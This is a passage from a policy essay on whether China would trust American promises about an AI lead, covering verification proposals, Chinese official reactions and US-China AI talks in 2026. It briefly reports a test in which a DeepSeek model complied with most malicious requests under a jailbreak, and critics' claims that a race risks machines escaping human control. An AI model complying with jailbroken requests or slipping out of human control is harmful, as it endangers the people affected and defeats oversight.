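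Anthropic's paper leaves out Chinese fear of American AI, though it quotes evidence of it. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own, to selected partners. The paper quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who reacted by comparing the Chinese to people sharpening swords while their opponent sets up a machine gun. Anthropic cites this to show that policymakers have a chance to extend the American lead. It also warns that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. Since an American company built it first, a Chinese official could apply the same reasoning to the American government.

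### When a rival can accept without trusting

China might accept an American offer that it didn't believe, if every alternative were worse. A simple calculation shows when that would be so. Suppose, using invented numbers, that China values the possible outcomes like this:

- 100 if it accepts the deal and America keeps its word
- 0 if it accepts and America breaks its word
- 80 if it sabotages the American effort successfully, so that neither side dominates
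- −50 if the sabotage fails and China loses the war that follows

Let *t* be China's estimate of the chance that America keeps its word, and *s* the chance that sabotage works. Accepting the deal is worth 100*t*. Sabotage is worth 80*s* − 50(1 − *s*), or 130*s* − 50.

Late in the race, when America is far ahead, sabotage might have only a 20 percent chance of working. Sabotage is then worth 26 − 50 = −24 to China, so China should accept the deal even if it is certain that America will cheat. With these numbers, China's trust in America stops affecting the decision once the chance of successful sabotage falls below about 38 percent (50/130). In this case, Aschenbrenner is right that China would have no alternative.

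Earlier in the race, the chance might be 80 percent. Sabotage is then worth 104 − 50 = 54. China's leaders can see that if they wait, they will have only a promise they can't enforce, so they should wait only if they think there is at least a 54 percent chance that America will eventually keep its word. Even if they could accept America's offer without trust once it is made, they may need a lot of trust years earlier, when they decide whether to let the race run.

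The calculation leaves out other possible Chinese responses, such as stealing the technology or doubting that superintelligence is close. It also treats China as one person with settled values. But it shows why the timing of a deal matters as much as its terms, and why a promise China could verify would be worth more to both sides if it came early.

### What would let China check

Amodei says more about verification in *We Must Pace the Frontier* than in his earlier essays. He proposes three steps to slow AI development enough for safety work to keep up. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic has committed to doing. Companies in democracies would then agree on common standards and limits. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously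 how hard it is to verify compliance.

An Anthropic co-founder thinks that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and a requirement to test powerful models before release. A "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves might follow. He considers a full global pause unlikely because it would be hard to verify.

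This is a change from *The Adolescence of Technology*, published earlier the same year, in which Amodei could not see how anyone would convince authoritarian countries to stop. A narrow agreement also requires less trust than Aschenbrenner's deal. Both countries have reason to stop terrorists from making biological weapons, whatever they think of each other, and each would lose little if the other cheated for a while.

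Evaluators inside American companies could tell outsiders whether a company was training models as carefully and slowly as it had promised, though it is unclear whether Chinese officials would believe them. Officials who did believe them could still fear what the American government would do with the finished model, since the evaluators could not tell them that.

Anthropic has elsewhere treated verification as something both sides need. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes it as writing that a meaningful pause would involve laboratories in several countries and require "that each can verify that the others have actually stopped". That standard would give China and the United States the same right to check on each other. Anthropic did not apply it to the promises implied in its May paper, which does not discuss how Beijing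 would know what America intended.

Like Anthropic, Fist and colleagues want a longer American lead partly for leverage in international negotiations. They also want the government to speed up research on technology that could verify agreements between "mutually distrustful parties". In using that phrase, they accept that China will distrust the United States rather than try to persuade it not to. O'Keefe's coalition would also give outsiders something to observe, because its members would commit to regulating their own most advanced AI and their laws would be public. However, domestic safety laws contain little about military use.

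Verification technology may not be ready in time. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, interviewed arms control negotiators and concluded that a treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. In an interview with Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, they predicted that Trump and Xi would negotiate directly after an AI disaster with a large death toll, then find that they had no reliable way to verify that the other had stopped. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* concludes that if verification is going to be difficult, governments should start designing it early. The institute also doubts that developing countries will cooperate with a system they were left out of designing, and China would have at least as much reason to object.

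### Authors who expect sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to try to stop a rival's superintelligence project rather than wait for the winner's offer. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that other states will feel threatened whether or not the rival can control the system, because a rival that keeps control can dominate everyone else, and one that loses it puts everyone in danger. These states will start with spying and cyberattacks on the project's training runs, and will bomb its data centres as a last resort. The three call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

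Their argument is the clearest statement in this literature that a leading state's good intentions will not stop rivals from acting against it. A rival that thought America's intentions were probably good would still have to consider an accident, a change of government or its own misjudgement. They criticise proposals for a secret American crash programme partly for assuming that rivals would accept permanent inferiority when they could act to prevent it.

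A paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines whether China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, as this theory assumes. China is unlikely to risk a war to stop a project it doesn't expect to work. Chinese leaders might doubt that superintelligence is near, believe that their own companies can catch up, or trust the United States not to abuse a lead. Since any of these beliefs could explain restraint, American officials should not assume that China feels safe if it does nothing as the American lead grows.

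Aschenbrenner, who wants a decisive lead, also expects China to resist. He writes that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous" at the start, because there will be little time to disable an enemy's computing clusters before its lead becomes irreversible. The deal he proposes is meant partly to avoid such a last-ditch attack. The weakness of his plan is the gap between when he expects attacks and when he would offer the deal.

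In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) also asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Bauschard, who writes a blog on education and AI, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he suggests that China might think it was running out of time to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

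A writer can expect a rival to attack without understanding that it is afraid. Hendrycks and his co-authors come close to saying that China would be afraid, since in their account any state in its position would attack. Aschenbrenner mostly describes what China could do and why he thinks America must prevent it from winning.

### Do the plans depend on trust?

None of these authors writes that others already know America means no harm, as Truman and Dulles claimed.

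Some AI companies and national-security authors make offers that depend on a rival's trust without saying so. Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference is the clearest example, at least until China runs out of alternatives. Amodei's offer in *Machines of Loving Grace* is another, because a country that gives up competing has to believe it will keep receiving the benefits after it loses the power to insist on them. Anthropic's May paper depends less on trust. Beijing could cooperate on a trade dispute for immediate gains without trusting anyone, but a deterrent requires it to believe that America will leave it alone if it behaves.

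Other plans, such as containment and export controls, are meant to work without China's trust or consent. The *AI Action Plan* quotes President Trump as calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and its main proposals concern American industry, exports and security. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump has since said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government that expects to win outright has less need to consider what its rival believes. Such a plan can go badly wrong if the rival would rather fight than lose, but that would be a mistake about power or resolve, and need not involve misjudging how the rival sees America.

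Politicians of both parties use the same language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China in the AI race and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said that "we want to win against China". The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning what it regards as an economic and technological race. The institute treats a Chinese proposal for a world AI cooperation organization mainly as an attempt to build a rival to Western institutions. That may well be correct, but a Chinese analyst could read an American offer to share the benefits of AI in much the same way, and research on reactive devaluation suggests that many people would.

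The same questions apply to the other companies. At that hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which implies a lead worth protecting but leaves open how China would respond. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm backs AI companies, has written that the greatest risk of AI is that China achieves global dominance and the West does not. When Amodei published his September essay, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk gave it general support but did not comment on its demands about China, according to TVN24's *Chiny wbrew trendowi. "Sianie strachu"*, a Polish news report. Anthropic has exposed itself to more criticism by writing about this subject in detail, but saying little about how China would react does not show that a company understands the matter better.

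These texts can't prove that any of their authors is biased. The authors were trying to persuade American readers to act, and a long discussion of Chinese fears might have weakened the case. An author who has thought carefully about how an American lead looks from Beijing, and decided that Beijing's view must not affect policy, could write the same pages as one who has never considered it. Acheson, for example, gave no hint in his Senate testimony of his earlier memorandum on Soviet fears. A better test would be to have the authors predict how Chinese officials would interpret an American lead, as proposed earlier for surveys.

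Commercial interest, and not only psychology, may explain what the authors leave out. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the charge that many prominent promoters of the race stand to gain directly from it through investment and looser regulation. Anthropic, which filed a draft for a stock market listing in June 2026, would face weaker Chinese competitors if Washington adopted its proposals on chips and on copying from American models. Such interests don't show that an argument is wrong, and Anthropic has also asked for rules that would burden its own business.

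### A lead can have other purposes

Amodei also wants a lead for a reason that doesn't require China to do anything. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of disaster, if researchers used the time to make the systems safe. In Bauschard's summary of his view, if the democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. A lead of 12 to 24 months would just about cover the delay he wants. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let America "cash in" part of it.

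Anthropic supports this argument with evidence that Chinese laboratories are less careful. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. If the leading models are dangerous, it matters who builds them first and how much time that developer has.

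ChinaTalk questions how large a lead this would take. Chinese laboratories have kept up partly by following the Americans, and ChinaTalk estimates that they would otherwise be about 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies slowed down, Chinese laboratories would have less to follow, so the gap would shrink by less than the length of the delay. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down somewhat without losing its lead, even without an agreement with China. If so, the safety argument requires a smaller lead than Anthropic wants.

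China, though, would find it hard to tell what the lead was for. An American lead that gave researchers two years to work on safety would also give the United States two years as the only country with the most powerful systems. Britain's navy before 1914 raised the same problem. Amodei might intend to use the whole lead for safety, but he does not control what the American government would do with it.

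### Critics of the race

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered *Machines of Loving Grace* in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that the entente would be racing towards a technology nobody knows how to control, so the machines would probably win rather than the United States or China. On this view, it hardly matters whether China trusts American intentions, because the Americans would be unable to carry them out. Amodei could reply that he never thought control was assured and that his later proposal to slow down is meant to gain time to solve that problem, though a race also makes it harder to stop and use that time.

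In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the main reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. If they are right, and rivals believe it too, those rivals have every reason to attack before they lose. Katzke and Futerman also expect a race to increase the risk of losing control of the technology and to endanger democracy in the winning country. They think the United States and China face something like Rousseau's stag hunt, in which both would gain from cooperating but each lacks assurance that the other will. The best reply is that nobody yet knows how to provide that assurance, and Aschenbrenner would add that no government will wait unarmed while researchers work on it.

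In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also grant, for the sake of argument, much of what supporters of a race believe, but they think the case for one still faces severe difficulties. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They take the case for racing to be about national self-interest and trace it to four assumptions, one of which is that another country is already racing or probably will.

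Whether China is racing is disputed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* includes the argument that the strong version of the race story comes almost entirely from the West, and that the actual race is between companies based mainly in the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), by Rendall and colleagues, adds that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. American talk of winning would then help push China into racing.

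Aschenbrenner also thinks that China had not yet mobilised when he was writing, but he gives a different reason to expect that it will. He argues that the CCP will notice what is at stake as AI becomes more impressive and profitable, whatever Americans say. Some evidence suggests that Chinese ambitions do not depend on American rhetoric. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* notes that President Xi Jinping told officials in October 2018 to occupy the high ground in critical and core AI technologies, years before American companies began to write about an entente. Still, wanting to be strong in an important technology is different from starting a crash programme to reach superintelligence first. If China began such a programme next year, both sides of this argument would claim to have predicted it, and the programme alone would not show which side was right about the cause.

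Some critics accuse Amodei of the mistake that Jervis described. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that he never discusses the security dilemma and so makes a spiral more likely. The section of *The Adolescence of Technology* on seizing power supports the complaint about the omission. Amodei considers the nuclear deterrent, possible defences and the balance of power there, but not how Beijing would interpret a democratic coalition with predominance. He does understand why such a lead would be frightening. In explaining why China must not gain one, he writes that if one country's military controlled such systems and others had nothing equivalent, the rest would be as helpless as mice at war with humans.

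In *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci objects mainly to the CEO's tone. He thinks it unrealistic to call China a grave danger and then expect it to negotiate, and he would put more emphasis on dangers that both countries recognise. Harsh words don't always prevent agreement, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms agreements while insulting each other. But they may do more harm when the weaker side has nothing else by which to judge the stronger one.

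### Whether the character of the regime matters

The most serious reply to these critics is that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one. Amodei points out that the CCP already runs a high-tech surveillance state and has used AI in its repression of the Uyghurs. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police officers willing to carry out their orders, and AI might remove that need. Aschenbrenner also cites the crushing of freedom in Hong Kong and the Chinese government's threats to take Taiwan by force. He says he favours democracies because he doesn't know what the right values are and trusts open societies to discover and correct their mistakes, not simply because "our values are better".

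On this argument, judging the two countries differently is no more a bias than finding a police force less threatening than a criminal gang. If the CCP wants to dominate other countries, reassuring it could also fail or even encourage it, as British concessions encouraged Hitler.

Amodei ranks democracies that are strong in AI second among the actors that worry him most, after the CCP, and AI companies fourth. He warns that democratic governments could turn autonomous weapons against their own people, and he wants to ban these governments from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or propaganda. He proposes that they use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

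These concerns are mostly about what a democracy might do to its own citizens. The Fourth Amendment, which he cites as an existing protection against surveillance, does little for people in China. Chinese officials can't vote in American elections or sue the Pentagon. An American who trusts his country's institutions to restrain its use of AI may be right about how they work for him and still overestimate how much they reassure a foreign government.

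The argument about regimes can justify wanting the United States to stay ahead, but it gives the CCP no reason to feel safe if it does. If anything, it gives the CCP reason to worry, because a democracy that objects mainly to how China is governed has a motive to interfere there. Chinese leaders who think the objection is sincere will find it harder to believe a promise of noninterference. Aschenbrenner's deal would have to overcome this distrust, and Amodei's call to degrade autocracies from the inside would deepen it.

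## What Chinese officials and analysts say about an American lead in AI

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, has come closer than any of these authors to claiming that China knows it has nothing to fear. On 1 December 2026 he told an audience in Washington that the United States was not trying to strangle China or change its regime. He thought the Chinese understood that "these guys are not trying to put their hands around our throats", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). In the same talk he insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the Indo-Pacific.

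Colby was describing American policy as a whole rather than AI policy, and he may have had evidence for his view, since he talks to Chinese officials. In public, though, Chinese officials describe American AI policy as an attempt to hold China down.

### Containment, monopoly and hacking

Their most persistent complaint is about US restrictions, in place since 2022, on which computer chips China can buy. In October 2025 a Commerce Ministry spokeswoman, He Yongqian, accused the United States of "coercing other countries to join in suppressing and containing China". The translation comes from *US “seriously distorts and exaggerates China’s measures”?*, an issue of Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics.

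Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which asked Washington to keep the chip restrictions, drew several replies within two days. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun, who warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, wrote that the essay was a "Cold War playbook" for AI presented as a concern for safety. Meanwhile, the Commerce Ministry rejected as groundless an American charge that Chinese developers had copied American models, and accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry".

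The editors were partly right, because Amodei did want to hold China back. But he was also asking American companies, including his own, to slow down, which would be odd if safety were only a pretext. A Chinese reader who distrusts him can still dismiss that, since his plan would keep China behind whether or not he was sincere.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, sounded more frightened. In an essay posted the day after Amodei's, he wrote that "certain nations and organizations" could now find software vulnerabilities at scale and carry out complex hacking. He cited the capabilities of Anthropic's and OpenAI's technology and warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Anthropic had given the same warning in May about what the CCP might do with a model like Mythos. Chen also feared that hostile forces could use AI against "our political, institutional, and ideological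 security", which largely means the Party's hold on power. He had some reason to fear this, since Amodei had called for weakening autocracies from the inside.

Chen had voiced similar worries a year earlier, when he accused certain countries of "exploiting their first-mover advantage to establish cyber hegemony" (Jiang, 2025, *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats*). He called such behaviour the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity. In April 2026 he published a list of six kinds of threat in the Party's main theoretical journal. The list includes foreign-backed subversion, "hegemonic coercion" and the technology contest between great powers, according to Trivium China's *China’s spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026).

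These officials describe economic restriction, spying and subversion, but not the danger Aschenbrenner has in mind, in which an American superintelligence finds and disables China's missiles. An American promise not to attack would therefore not address much of what Chen fears.

### Scholars and company leaders

Chinese scholars and commentators vary more in tone. In a commentary from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one writer regrets that talk of "winning the AI race" dominates American policy discussions. The writer accepts that no major power wants to fall behind, but argues that AI is one of the few areas where China and the United States can still cooperate. This complaint about rivalry does not assume that anyone in Washington is malicious.

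A commentator for China-US Focus, a website on relations between the two countries, wrote that the "Mythos Moment" had unbalanced the world's technology and exposed the flaws of "Western technological hegemony". The commentator also thought it gave China an opportunity to break Western monopolies. The same event can both alarm Chinese observers and encourage them to compete harder.

Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, said in comments reported by KPBS that each country wants to stop the other from gaining a technological chokepoint. From Beijing's perspective, she said, it is unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. Anthropic called for both the restrictions and the cooperation in its May paper, but did not explain what that cooperation would look like.

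High Capacity's newsletter post *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) reports that Chinese company leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, while policymakers seem less focused on a race to reach it. Company leaders, like their American counterparts, have to impress investors and recruits, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what the government expects.

### Whether Chinese leaders believe in a decisive lead

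Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies three beliefs that make an American lead look decisive: that AGI is imminent, that it will arrive suddenly, and that whoever gets it first will dominate for good. Chinese leaders who rejected any one of these would have less to fear.

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) reports that most of China's influential policy advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it, and that the top leaders had not made AGI a national target. *China's AI strategy*, from the American think tank AEI, reports that most delegates at one of China's annual legislative sessions saw AGI as a distant goal with little bearing on the economy, though some had called for a crash programme the year before. The government's priority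 was to get existing AI into wide use. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes some of the results, including robotaxis, delivery drones and humanoid robots.

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* takes the opposite view. Its evidence includes Xi's instruction to the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. This translation is closer to Bostrom's phrase "decisive strategic advantage" than the original is. The Chinese phrase, *zhanling xianji, yingde youshi*, has no separate word for "decisive" and means roughly "seize the early opportunity and gain an advantage". Jamestown also finds AGI ambitions in an earlier speech by Xi, but this is a generous interpretation because the speech did not use the term. Xi plainly wants China to lead in AI, but a leader could want that for growth and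 military strength without believing that the first country to AGI will rule the rest.

The reports of Chinese doubt in the Wire China article and the High Capacity post also predate Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026. Chen's September essay suggests that American models have since made an impression on at least one minister.

In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they can get under American licences. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes him attributing this to their effort to build their own chips, in which he thought they were "probably many years behind". A government that expected the next two years to settle its fate would presumably buy every chip it could. Chinese leaders may not expect that, or they may think that relying on American chips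 is the greater danger.

A Chinese leader who doubts that AGI is near can stay calm about an American lead even if he deeply distrusts America. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he sees a 10 percent chance of superintelligence within five years, a 30 percent chance that it would give its owner lasting dominance, and a 90 percent chance that America would abuse that dominance. He would then put the danger at 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 3 percent. If a startling new model raised his first estimate to 60 percent, the danger would rise to 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.9, or about 16 percent, even though his opinion of America had not changed. An American who had mistaken his earlier calm for trust would be puzzled by his alarm and might suspect a hostile motive.

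### Two names for one dialogue

Trump and Xi first agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Negotiators began them in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

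Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the state news agency's report of the same agreement, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). When reporters asked about this, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson said only that China attached importance to the American position and respected its wording. (The reply appears in 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Chinese state media report carried by a Bulgarian newspaper.)

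The Trump administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", so Chinese officials did not necessarily reject the idea that machines will surpass people when they declined to use the term. But they avoided endorsing an American slogan and did not argue over it, and the White House presented their politeness as agreement.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the talks to protect both countries from AI risks and prevent misunderstandings. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

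Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Xi told Trump that the countries should keep AI "under human control", according to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese readout names no limits on military systems, and the written statements from the meeting do not include the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

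This difference could cause a misunderstanding in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's sense. If the Chinese army later fielded a weapon that picked its own targets, American officials might think China had broken a promise, while Chinese officials remembered agreeing only to a general principle. The Americans could face the same accusation, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command five days after Xi left Washington (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*).

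Bessent also told CNBC that the race and the talks were "two very different" matters, and said of the race, "We must stay ahead." Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails" with China and repeated that whoever wins the race wins. Chinese officials and editors separate the two less sharply. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), published a week before the summit by China Daily, another state newspaper, complained that Washington promoted cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China, and called this a contradiction between American words and deeds. Bessent treats the chip controls as a separate policy, but China Daily's editors use them to judge the offer of cooperation.

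The dispute over chips remained unresolved after Shenzhen, and the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on Chinese firms that rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. The two governments set the next round of AI talks for 27 November, led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system, a question the governments could discuss without settling who should be ahead.

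### China's own claims to mean no harm

Chinese leaders also present their intentions in AI as plainly good. Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and his government followed it with an Action Plan in July 2025. Both call for AI that benefits all humanity and for a central role for the United Nations. Chinese leaders have promised since the 1970s that their country will never seek hegemony.

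Xi told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation" rather than one country's "solo performance", and offered to help developing countries build their own AI (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Zhang and Chen (2026), of Fudan University, use similar language in *The rise of “sovereign AI” in the global south*. They describe China as a "natural member" of the Global South whose response to other countries' AI ambitions rests on equality and mutual benefit. The China-US Focus commentator wrote that China does not see itself as a strategic competitor in AI, which is hard to reconcile with Xi's instruction to the Politburo.

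Prominent Americans are not persuaded. At a Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned governments that AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". Guo replied that China opposed drawing ideological lines and advocated inclusive AI, according to NewsDrum's *China slams Vance’s ‘authoritarian regimes’ jibe on accessing AI*. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, argues that the CCP considers advanced AI essential to its military modernisation, political control and global influence. Two months after Chen described American models as the danger, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" in his CNBC interview and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier.

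The pattern resembles the one Bronfenbrenner described, but the American suspicions have some basis. China's 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), a British assessment from Chatham House, concludes that Beijing now also wants to set the rules for how others use AI. Nobody could enforce China's pledge never to seek hegemony if China were strong enough to break it, and Aschenbrenner's guarantee of noninterference has the same weakness. Not all analysts in the United States accept the official view of the contest. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, calls American concerns genuine but questions the belief that the first country to reach AGI gains a permanent advantage.

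A dispute over rare earths gives the clearest example of a Chinese official treating her country's good intentions as obvious. In October 2025, China expanded its export controls on these metals, which many high-technology products need. After other governments became alarmed, the official, He Yongqian, said that the United States was distorting the measures and "deliberately fueling unnecessary misunderstanding and panic". She added that the United States was "judging others by its own standards", which is close to a charge of mirror imaging.

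Her explanation assumed that foreigners would have stayed calm if Washington had left them alone. But Sinocism observed that China had created controls it could switch on at any time, which gave other countries reason to worry whatever the Americans said. American officials defend their chip controls in much the same way, as narrow measures that only a government with bad intentions would resent. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's surveys found that people in both countries failed to see how their own country could seem threatening to others, and that this was more common in China.

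He Yongqian may not have believed what she said, of course. It is a spokeswoman's job to blame somebody else.

### How much public statements reveal

The same problem affects every Chinese complaint about American AI. Officials may complain of containment because they are afraid, because they want the chip controls lifted, or because criticism of America is popular at home. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Chinese leaders seriously fear an American lead. If they do, they will almost certainly complain, say with probability 0.95. If they don't, they will probably complain anyway, say with probability 0.85. Then:

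- chance that they are afraid and complain: 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57
- chance that they are not afraid and complain: 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34
- chance that they are afraid, given that they complained: 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.34) = 0.63, or 63%

With these invented numbers, the complaint raised the estimate by only three points. Silence would have been more informative, because it would have lowered the estimate to 33 percent (0.03 / 0.09).

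Some of these statements are better evidence of what officials believe than others. Guo was answering a reporter ten days before a summit, and Xinhua carried his words to foreign readers in English. Chen wrote his April article for Party members and has given similar warnings for at least a year, so he was probably not just bargaining before that summit. But he has another motive, because a security minister who describes grave threats can expect a larger budget. American intelligence agencies made a serious mistake in 1984 when they dismissed Soviet alarm as propaganda, but accepting Chinese alarm because it appears in a Party journal would be just as careless.

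Private conversations may not settle the matter either. Chinese officials may have told Colby that they do not think America is trying to strangle them, but he was speaking days before another meeting between Trump and Xi. Both governments wanted relations to look steady, and officials who were afraid would have had good reason not to tell him.

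## Tests of ways to correct the error or make good intentions credible

An official in Colby's position needs to find out how his country looks to Chinese leaders and, if they are frightened, to give them a reason not to be. A government can understand a rival's fear and still have no way to relieve it. Researchers have tested ways to do both, mostly on students and survey respondents.

### Imagining the other side's view

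The usual advice for correcting the error is perspective taking, which psychologists distinguish from empathy, or connecting with the other party's feelings. Longmire and Harrison (2018), in *Seeing their side versus feeling their pain*, pooled 304 samples to separate the effects of the two at work and tested whether those effects depended on how people's interests were tied together. Both can help colleagues build trust, according to *Working Together is Easier if You Can Distinguish Perspective-Taking From Empathy*, from the McCombs School of Business. This may not carry over to rivals, who may gain from each other's losses, because colleagues usually want the same firm to prosper.

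In negotiations, perspective taking seems more useful than empathy. Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008), in *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, found in three studies that perspective taking helped people discover hidden agreements and win more for themselves. Empathy helped much less, and sometimes made a deal harder to find.

In *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart*, Gilin, Maddux and colleagues (2013) used a simulated arms race, played over several rounds, that required players to work out an opponent's strategic intentions. People naturally inclined to take others' perspectives did better, both in claiming gains for themselves and in finding gains for both sides, but naturally empathetic people did not. The result reversed in a second game, where players had to judge who would form a coalition with them. Scientific American reported that volunteers told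 to focus on empathy in that game doubled their chances of a match.

The arms race result is encouraging, but it is a correlation, and people who are good at seeing other points of view may be good at strategy games for other reasons. Doing well in the game also doesn't show that a player understood how he looked to his opponent, because a player can predict an opponent's next move from the previous three.

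Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *From Glue to Gasoline*, found that perspective taking can make a competitive relationship worse. In one experiment, described in APS's *The Dark Side of Empathy*, participants thought about either a competitor or someone they had cooperated with, then reported how many anagrams they had solved. Anyone who claimed more than two was lying. Participants who took a competitor's perspective were more likely to exaggerate than those who took a cooperator's. Pierce and colleagues suggest that imagining a competitor's thoughts makes people expect exploitation, so they cheat first. They advise competitors to keep some psychological distance, which is nearly the opposite of the usual advice to diplomats.

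Lying about anagrams is very different from building missiles, but Kertzer, Brutger and Quek's survey in China and the United States had a similar result, with perspective taking often pushing people towards escalation.

Taking the other side's perspective has only a small effect on cooperation, even when the subject is less threatening. Don Casler and Dylan Groves asked nearly 5,000 Americans about a hypothetical treaty on climate change or nuclear proliferation, and told some to consider it first from the point of view of China's or India's leader. According to the Journal of Politics blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, this barely changed overall support for the treaty. But it noticeably raised support among independents and moderate Republicans, mainly because they felt warmer towards the other country rather than because they had carefully worked out what its leader wanted.

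### Trying harder without seeing better

All of this advice assumes that people judge another mind more accurately when they try to imagine it. In *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), Eyal, Steffel and Epley first surveyed 336 online workers, 68 percent of whom predicted that perspective takers would be more accurate. The researchers then ran 25 experiments and found no consistent evidence that they were.

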